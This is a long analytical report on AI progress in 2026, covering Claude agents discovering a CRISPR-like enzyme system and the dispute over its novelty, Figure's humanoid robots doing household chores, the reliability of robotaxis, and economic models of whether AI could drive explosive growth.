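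Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested the proteins, considers Claude at least as good as an expert at running the design programs, each of which could take a researcher hours to set up. Adaptyv adds that AI cannot "solve all diseases" yet. A binder is only a starting point for a medicine, which must also reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do no serious harm.

R&D World reports that in January Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the FDA on its own.

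### The CRISPR-like system

Anthropic's most ambitious biological result in 2026 came from a search for new enzymes. CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, began in the same way. In 1987 scientists noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA, which later proved to be part of a defence against viruses. Amodei's essay cites CRISPR as a discovery that could have come sooner, because about 25 years passed before anyone used it to edit genes.

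On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found something similar with "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The work ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 protein families that might work alongside them, and sent the scientists 19 reports.

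An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent then worked out how many copies there were, and checked both known systems and published papers for anything similar before it reported the find. The system it found consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. It lacks the cutting genes that sit near the repeats in CRISPR.

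In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists then found that cells copy the repeats into a set of short RNAs, which suggests that the repeats have a function. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. The search had taken less than a day, but in early October, after weeks of further work, they still did not know what the system does.

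Researchers at the University of Copenhagen soon disputed that the find was new. They had been studying the same structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had described the pattern in unpublished doctoral work there, called Claude's result "essentially the same finding". The team had also shared its research with Claude while using it as a tool. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

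Anthropic denied that the Copenhagen data could have reached the project, saying in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team cannot read them. If so, the overlap supports part of Anthropic's claim, since specialists had independently thought the same pattern worth years of study. It also reveals a weakness in how the agents judged novelty, because the published literature they searched does not include other laboratories' unpublished findings.

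The dispute affects how much the result shows about AI doing science alone. Noticing a pattern in 200,000 clusters within a day is impressive even if someone else saw it first. But Amodei's argument relies on AI having the judgement of a great biologist, so it matters more whether Claude chose to look in the right place or people pointed it there. Outsiders could settle much of that question if Anthropic published the full instructions, the agents' logs, and the 18 reports that did not lead to an announcement.

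## Humanoid robots and driverless cars

Housework and driving test how far AI's gains carry over to physical tasks. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported that its robots had completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had never entered before. Driverless taxis are further along and already carry paying passengers, but engineers needed about 15 years to get from the first successful desert race to a public service.

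### The Helix 2.5 test

Figure ran the test itself. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the 30 homes around San Francisco and done no new training for them. The robots ran a new AI model, Helix 2.5, and had three tasks. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* gives the rules:

- in the living room, put away every one of 13 to 15 scattered toys;
- fold towels completely and place them in a basket;
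- make a bed, with the pillows and the corners of the quilt pulled up to the top third and everything flat.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 robot trials. A trial counted as a failure if the robot finished only part of the task or a person had to step in for safety. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 52% to 61%. The true interval is probably wider, because there were only 30 homes and trials in the same home have a lot in common.

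Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance because the homes and objects were new to the robots, but the robots had already practised all three tasks elsewhere. Before the test, an AI model and then human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding didn't appear in the data used to teach the tasks.

The comparison with a second model is more informative than the 56%. Figure trained both models on the same task data with the same design and settings, but first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, a huge collection of videos of people doing everyday things. The second model, which did not get this earlier training, succeeded in 9% of trials. Figure describes the evaluation as blind, which presumably means the scorers did not know which model was running.

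No test task made up more than 1.90% of Index, so the gain did not come from a dataset dominated by towel folding. But even 1.9% can be a lot of video. People upload about 35 minutes of footage every second, or 50,400 hours a day, so 1.9% of one day's uploads is more than 950 hours before Figure filters out the poor material.

Other robots had worked in unfamiliar homes before. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (April 2025) called doing even simple tasks in new settings the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that the company trained the π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes, and that it could then tidy bedrooms and make beds in others, though it often failed on the first try. Figure's contribution is to use a humanoid, which has to balance, walk round the bed and reach across it,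 and to publish a success rate with strict rules.

The robots were slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that one took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Figure also chose the tasks, the objects and the homes. 爱范儿's reviewer was disappointed to see only three tasks, and noted that rented houses may lack everyday mess, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable down the side of the sofa. According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), Figure itself cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

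### How errors add up over a long job

If a job has 50 steps and one failure ruins it, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its jobs. The table assumes that failures are independent. The last column shows the results if the robot notices a failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success.

| Success per step | Finishes 14 steps | Finishes 50 steps | Finishes 50 steps with one retry each |
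|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 95% | 49% | 8% | 88% |
| 99% | 87% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The 14-step column roughly matches the toy-tidying task. Figure's overall scores average three tasks, but if they applied to tidying alone and each toy was one step, a 56% completion rate would mean success with about 96% of toys, and a 9% rate about 84%. Training on Index would have cut the error rate per toy by a factor of four, from 16% to 4%, and so increased the share of rooms finished sixfold. Finishing 90% of rooms would require another fivefold cut, to fewer than one error in 130 toys.

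A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps and can retry each one once does as well as a robot that succeeds at 99% without retrying. When Helix 2.5 fails to grasp something, it steps back, changes position and tries again, sometimes from the other side of the bed. Its 56% success rate therefore already includes many recoveries, and the remaining failures presumably come from mistakes it didn't notice or couldn't fix.

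Software agents have the same problem with long tasks, but they can usually go back to a saved copy of their work. A robot can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a towel, but not from others, such as breaking a glass. Rivière and Denain think cooking is especially hard partly because its timing makes many errors impossible to correct.

### From images to movement

A robot model takes an instruction and the robot's sensor readings and outputs commands for its motors. Figure's *Helix* divides this work between two networks that run at different speeds. The slow one is a vision-language model, which is similar to the models behind chatbots but can also interpret images. It interprets the instruction using images of the scene and passes the goal to the fast network as a list of numbers. The fast network combines that list with the latest sensor readings and issues new movement commands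 200 times a second.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the next version, in which a fast network controls the whole body, from the legs to the individual fingers, using cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the position of every joint. Figure added a third network, trained entirely in simulation, to keep the robot upright.

Training mostly works by imitation. The model predicts the next movement from a recording of somebody doing a task, and training then adjusts its parameters to make the prediction more accurate, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. But a five-minute job takes 60,000 commands at 200 a second, and each one changes what the robot sees next. A slightly wrong movement can leave the hand in a position that no recording covers, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

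Ordinary language models can help with the parts of a robot's job that resemble their usual work, such as working out that a mug goes in the cupboard, but they don't help it grip the handle. Rivière and Denain expect them to play a growing role in interpreting requests, deciding where objects belong and keeping track of multi-step plans. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose.

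Figure built Helix 02 on an existing vision-language model, so the robot started with some of what that model had learned. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and did all its pretraining on Index, 腾讯科技 reports. The jump from 9% to 56% therefore didn't come from anything a chatbot had learned from text. Robotics did borrow the method of training first on a large, varied dataset and then on a small, specific one. This kind of transfer is slower because somebody has to gather the data for each new field.

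### The cost of practice

Makers of language models could start with the text of the internet, but nobody had a comparable record of robots at work, so companies have tried several other sources of training data. Tesla has people in sensor suits guide its Optimus robots through a task. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid trained only on video of humans learned to navigate in response to spoken-style instructions.

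Figure has since made collecting such video a separate business. 爱范儿 reports that when the Index app launched under that name in August, it had already been downloaded 264,000 times in 108 countries, and users had uploaded more than 16 million videos. Figure had by then paid contributors $15 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the next 12 months.

Video of people shows where a hand goes but not how hard it squeezes, and a human hand has different joints and skin from a robot's. Whether a glass slips depends on friction, which changes if the glass is wet. A towel is harder to handle because it takes a new shape every time someone picks it up.

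Simulation could in principle replace physical practice, and for some skills it does. Helix 02 learned to balance in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. But small errors in simulated friction or softness matter much more when a robot handles objects than when it walks across a room, so companies still need real trials for handling.

Computers can check a million programming answers in minutes, but a million five-minute trials on real robots would take 83,000 hours. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would need six weeks, and staff would have to scatter the toys again after each attempt. Motors and fingers would wear out, and a bad mistake might injure somebody. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared pretrained robot models with models trained for a single task, using 47,000 simulated trials and only 1,800 real ones. The pretrained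 model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was much easier to make computers reason like adults, for example at draughts, than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort or awareness, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The events of 2026 fit his observation, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that robots failed to finish 44% of their chores. If Moravec was right about the cause, though, physical skill depends on a great deal of hidden learning, and more data should eventually supply it.

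### Reliability and speed

Rivière and Denain surveyed what robots could do on their own in February 2026, seven months before Helix 2.5. They left out machines that follow a fixed script or have a remote operator. The table gives some of their findings, many of which are based on the companies' own reports.

| Task | Success rate | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in an Amazon warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Commercial use |
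| Folding napkins (Dyna Robotics) | 99.4% | 60% of human | Commercial use for towels and napkins |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | About 95% | A quarter of human | One-hour demonstration |
| Folding jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | A tenth of human, or less | Laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | No robot has done it | Unknown | Early research |

Robots do best where the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's picking robot is a fixed arm in an area without people, and it signals for help when it can't handle an item. Dyna's robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for commercial laundries, where the towels are much alike. Almost none of the demonstrations in the survey showed a robot handling new objects in a new place, and the survey's general rule is to assume that robots can't do this until someone demonstrates it. Laundry and tidying were the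 two household exceptions, and Helix 2.5 strengthens the case for both.

For most tasks in the survey, robots took 3 to 10 times as long as people. A robot can partly make up for this by working 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot at a third of human speed does 6.7 hours of human work, which is most of a shift, and one at a tenth does two hours. In a home, the owner may not care how long the laundry takes if nobody has to supervise the robot.

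BMW's trial of Figure's previous robot is the best-documented factory pilot. Over ten months in 2025, at a plant in South Carolina, the robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to BMW figures reported by Salvador, it handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds, for over 30,000 cars. BMW also added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless coverage. The work was useful, but it was a single repetitive job in a place adapted for the robot, and conventional robots have done such jobs for decades. Humanoids at the Chinese battery maker CATL do a harder job, plugging flexible cables into battery packs. CATL says they are 99% reliable and work as fast as people.

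Home robots still rely on people. The company 1X is taking orders for its NEO humanoid at $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO will arrive with basic abilities, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. 爱范儿 reports that operators in virtual-reality headsets take over for almost anything complicated, including fetching water from the fridge. Any estimate of the robot's cost or autonomy should include the operators' time.

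### How many robots there are

Companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Two Chinese firms, Agibot and Unitree, shipped over 5,000 each, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, both listed in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000.

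Sales then sped up. ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes most of the growth to shops, theme parks and other public places.

Few of these machines replace a worker. In the first half of the year, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and another 19% to service and guidance, such as showing visitors around. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. The market researcher IDC (2026) similarly found in April that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

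By Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. Factories install around 300,000 conventional industrial robots in the same time. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted five million of those in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and 152 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Most are arms that repeat programmed movements. Physical automation can therefore be very large without much AI, but it grows steadily rather than explosively. At 9% a year, the number in operation takes eight years to double.

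Investors have become more cautious about humanoid robots. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reports that the robot maker Boston Dynamics shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators slowed a rush by humanoid companies to go public.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show how long it can take to turn a working demonstration into a service. In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2009 Google began a project that later became the company Waymo. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of the project's cars, and in October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix. By the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides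 a week in four American metropolitan areas.

Waymo therefore had paying passengers in cars with no one in the front seats two years before ChatGPT appeared. The recent gains in coding and mathematics may help driverless cars from now on, but they can't explain how the cars got this far. This makes robotaxis weaker evidence than they first appear that such gains carry over to the physical world.

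Driverless cars are evidence about which physical tasks AI will master first. Rivière and Denain rate navigation as the most mature ability in robotics, because it tolerates small errors. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. A car also doesn't have to grip anything, and it can usually slow down or stop when the situation is unclear. The same advantages help delivery robots, inspection drones and the thousands of driverless trucks that work in mines.

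People are far less forgiving of a rare serious mistake by a driverless car. In October 2023, a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024.

Waymo's researchers compared its driverless cars' crash record over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the human figures need adjusting because people don't report every crash. But the error in those figures would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

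The same miles are far too few to compare death rates. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused 0.7 deaths over that distance on average. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a single death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. Developers can't speed up this testing much with better software, just as a drug company can't shorten a year of treatment.

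Waymo also chose where to drive, starting in sunny suburbs with wide streets and expanding one mapped area at a time. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still listed geographical limits, and in some cases human monitoring, among the conditions under which robotaxis work. Household robots have no similarly easy place to start, because they must work in a different home for every customer from the first day.

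### Whether progress will speed up

Figure's strongest evidence for faster progress is a data-scaling experiment. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and measured how well each predicted the next movement in recordings it hadn't seen. The error fell smoothly with every doubling of the data. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the largest run's error before training it, and the forecast was off by only 0.54% of the total change in error across the range. Language models improved in the same predictable way, which persuaded companies to spend billions on larger ones.

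Adcock says data and computing power are Figure's main bottlenecks, and money can buy both. Figure wants a hundred times more data and has a $3.5 billion computing agreement with the cloud company Nscale, though the first chips won't arrive until the second half of 2027. Training that needs less data would also help. Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of Helix 02 with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it. A company can also copy an improved model to every robot it has sold.

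But the experiment measured errors in predicted movements, and nobody has shown how those errors affect whether a robot finishes its chores. A modest drop in errors per step can produce a large jump in completed jobs, but the gains could level off if the remaining failures come from things that video doesn't show, such as grip. The hundredfold increase Figure plans is between six and seven doublings, and it has tested three. One company has run one test of three tasks, so outsiders repeating it on chores they chose would be more informative than another point on the curve.

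Robot hardware will improve more slowly than AI models. Rivière and Denain put the price of a Figure 03 robot at $130,000. They think many consumers would buy a robot at around $20,000 if it could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. Battery life is another limit, at about two hours for the best four-legged robots.

Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. If shipments kept tripling every year, the cumulative total would pass today's five million industrial robots during 2030. IDC forecasts only about 510,000 shipments that year, which implies annual growth of roughly 80%. Either rate would be extraordinary for a manufactured product, but even if a perfect household model existed, building enough robots to run it would take years unless robots took over much of the work.

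## Adoption, productivity and growth in the wider economy

In an economic singularity, growth would keep rising from year to year, which has not happened in America. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only about 2.2% over the year as a whole. So far, building data centres has added more to growth than any clear gains from using them.

### Nordhaus's six tests

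In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, fast enough to double an economy in less than four years. The cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but this did not speed up the whole economy, which also needs labour, energy and materials.

According to Nordhaus, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace those other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, businesses shift towards computers and software as these get cheaper. This "information capital" then earns a growing share of income, and because the economy can keep producing more of it, growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each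 year, growth rose sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus then looked for six signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of a singularity | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Estimates were too close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s |
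| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | It had gained almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | It was rising, but from a low level |
| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | Negative | There was no broad acceleration |

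The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of technology. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them would have productivity gains that other factors couldn't explain.

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at the rate Nordhaus measured, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. This estimate assumes a linear trend, so it is a poor way to date an accelerating change. The tests are more useful for checking whether an acceleration has begun, and it had not begun by 2015.

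### The same indicators in 2026

U.S. GDP grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1%. But quarterly rates vary widely, and a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of just 0.2% at the end of 2025. Growth over the last four quarters averaged about 2.2%, which is below the long-run average.

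Productivity is a better test because it excludes growth that comes from more hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, revised up from 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. The period since late 2019 includes the pandemic and begins three years before ChatGPT, so its average cannot isolate the effect of AI.

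Productivity fell by 0.1% over the year in manufacturing but rose by 5.0% in corporations outside finance. Growth of 5% would be remarkable if it lasted, but the bureau doesn't estimate how much of the increase came from AI.

Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Of all the indicators, this one has moved most clearly in the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. If everything else counts as capital's share, as in Nordhaus's broad definition, that share is now 47.3% and would take another 70 years to reach 80% at the pace Nordhaus measured. Capital's share was rising long before language models existed, so its latest rise may have other causes.

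Information capital is growing fast. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter and investment in software at 9.6%. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, reports that computer prices also rose, at an annual rate of 13.1%, after a period of decline. Nordhaus's mechanism depends on information capital continuing to get cheaper, but demand for AI is currently pushing its price up.

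*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July note by three Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), nearly repeats Nordhaus's last test. The economists sorted industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, than in the least exposed, such as construction. But each group has kept roughly to its earlier trend, so the gap is not clear evidence of an AI effect.

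### Building data centres and using AI

GDP counts a data centre when it is built, whether or not it later proves useful. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to a combined $740 billion in 2026, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The same four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

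Much of the money goes abroad. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. GDP subtracts imports, so the purchase adds nothing to it. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Fed economists' estimates of this effect. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports were subtracted and only 0.14 afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 points after imports, about a third of that quarter's growth. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related imports roughly cancelled out investment in computers and software in the third quarter. His calculation does not separate the construction of data centres and power stations, which creates more work inside the country.

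Baker argues that rising share prices in the AI boom have encouraged people to spend more, but that data centres are taking construction workers away from other projects. Investment in business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter.

Continued high spending on data centres would not by itself keep raising growth, because growth depends on the increase in spending rather than its level. Going from $410 billion to $740 billion adds $330 billion of spending, but if the four companies spent $740 billion again in 2027, their spending would add nothing to growth that year. Any further contribution would have to come from what people do with the data centres.

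That contribution should appear as higher output per hour in the industries that buy AI. When a law firm pays for an AI service, the payment is a cost of producing legal work, and GDP doesn't count it separately from that work. GDP rises only if the firm's clients get more or better advice, or if people the firm no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

### How widely businesses use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Both surveys count users, not how much work AI does. Soto and colleagues cite other surveys in which use remains shallow even when many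 firms report using AI.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that has not risen. But profits may understate AI's benefits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so the benefit goes to their customers.

As a rough calculation, if the 16% of employees who use AI daily produce 20% more than they would without it, and everyone else's output is unchanged, total output would be 3.2% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about one percentage point to annual productivity growth. The latest figure of 2.4% is consistent with this if productivity would otherwise have grown by about 1.3%, close to its rate in the previous business cycle. It is also consistent with AI having no effect if the underlying trend is back at its long-run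 average. The national figures therefore rule out an explosive gain from AI so far, but not a useful one.

Call centres are a good place to look for jobs lost to AI, because the work is mostly talking and typing. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. It is about 2% a year, which is slow for a job that AI seems well suited to. In the Philippines, a centre of the industry, firms say they added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs stay in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

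### Why free tasks may add little

In an essay, Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't change construction. Because think-pieces can't replace housing, the economy might only double in size. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As some things become cheaper, people spend more of their income on whatever is still hard to produce, and total growth comes to depend on those things.

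The constant-elasticity formula used for research labour and chips also applies to the wider economy. If the amount of other work stays the same, making half of all tasks free can at most double output with an elasticity of 0.5. The limit rises to 16 times the original output with an elasticity of 0.8, and there is no limit at 1 or above.

The result also depends on what happens to the people who used to do the free tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, twice as many people would do the other half of the work, and output could quadruple. The table gives the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, for an elasticity of 0.5.

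| Share of tasks that become free | Displaced workers do nothing else | Displaced workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Writing software might make up only 2% of the economy. If so, even unlimited free software would make the economy just 2% to 4% richer. But if AI could do 90% of all work for free, output could rise at least tenfold, even with growth limited by the work AI can't do. The Baumol effect is therefore a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from better coding alone, but a much weaker one against expecting it from AI that can do most jobs.

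Computers are the standard example. The growth economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), points out that a modern desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

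Estimates built on this idea can be very low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits such a model to American data and finds that past automation helped mostly by handing tasks to machines, whose productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), the model has AI raising output by only 4% by 2040. Coey thinks the assumption of weak links explains most of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry.

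### Three models of growth with AI

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published the best-known model in this field in 2017. In it, machines take over more and more tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the automated tasks are practically free, as in the last column of the table. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate of about 4% a year indefinitely. This could explain why two centuries of automation have produced steady growth rather than an explosion.

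Aghion and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to research, which is also limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase Ramani and Wang quote. But if machines did every task in research and production, growth in the model could accelerate without limit.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with enough compute, including physical work through machines. His model separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. As compute becomes abundant in his model, AI takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside the machines. Output then grows at the same rate as compute.

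People still earn wages in this economy, but never more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If $30 of compute can do an hour of someone's work, that hour pays at most $30, however rich the economy becomes. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Even so, Restrepo's model does not produce a singularity. If compute grows by 20% a year, so does output, which would meet Nordhaus's threshold but is still exponential growth. This holds even when AI does all the science, because compute then sets the pace of discovery. However, Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If AI also helped to build chips and power stations at an ever faster rate, growth in compute could accelerate, and growth in output would accelerate with it.

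The short paper *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes the assumption about physical work. It supposes that some essential physical tasks take vastly more compute than mental ones, or cannot be done with any amount. If AI can never do them, people keep a fixed share of income, and growth depends partly on how many people there are and how productive they become at physical work. If mental and physical work each count for half, and physical work does not increase, a 20% rise in compute raises output by only about 10%.

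In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of mental work, and compute grows by 22% a year. AI can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Between those dates, labour gets half of all income. The long wait depends on very rough numbers. If compute doubled every year instead, AI could do the physical work after about 27 years. Compute may also be the wrong measure, since Figure's robots lack data on household tasks as well as computing power.

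### A lag or a ceiling

The main reply to these figures is that statistics lag behind technology. Thomas Edison's company opened its first American power stations in 1882, but factories gained little at first from swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors, each driving its own machine. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

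Measured productivity can even fall at first. A company that spends a year reorganising its work around AI pays its staff for that year, but the statistics don't count the new way of working as output, and the benefit comes later. Soto and colleagues consider this kind of delay plausible for AI. They describe the economy as in a "buildout phase", with adoption still too shallow for large effects to be likely.

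The delay can explain why AI has had little measurable effect so far, but electricity and computers are poor precedents for a singularity. Ramani and Wang point out that even with steam, electricity and computers, long-run growth in income per person in the richest economy has never exceeded 3% a year. If AI follows the same path, its gains will be valuable but late, and growth will stay far below 20%. Anyone who expects more needs a reason to think AI is different, such as its ability to do the research that leads to further growth.

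Surveys that follow the same firms for several years could show whether AI's productivity gains are delayed or have reached a limit. If companies are still learning to use AI, early adopters should be pulling ahead, and their lead should grow with each year of experience. If AI has run into bottlenecks, their gains should level off even as they use it more. Soto and colleagues also suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries than in the rest. Those industries may already have been growing at a different rate, so the comparison has to account for their earlier trends.

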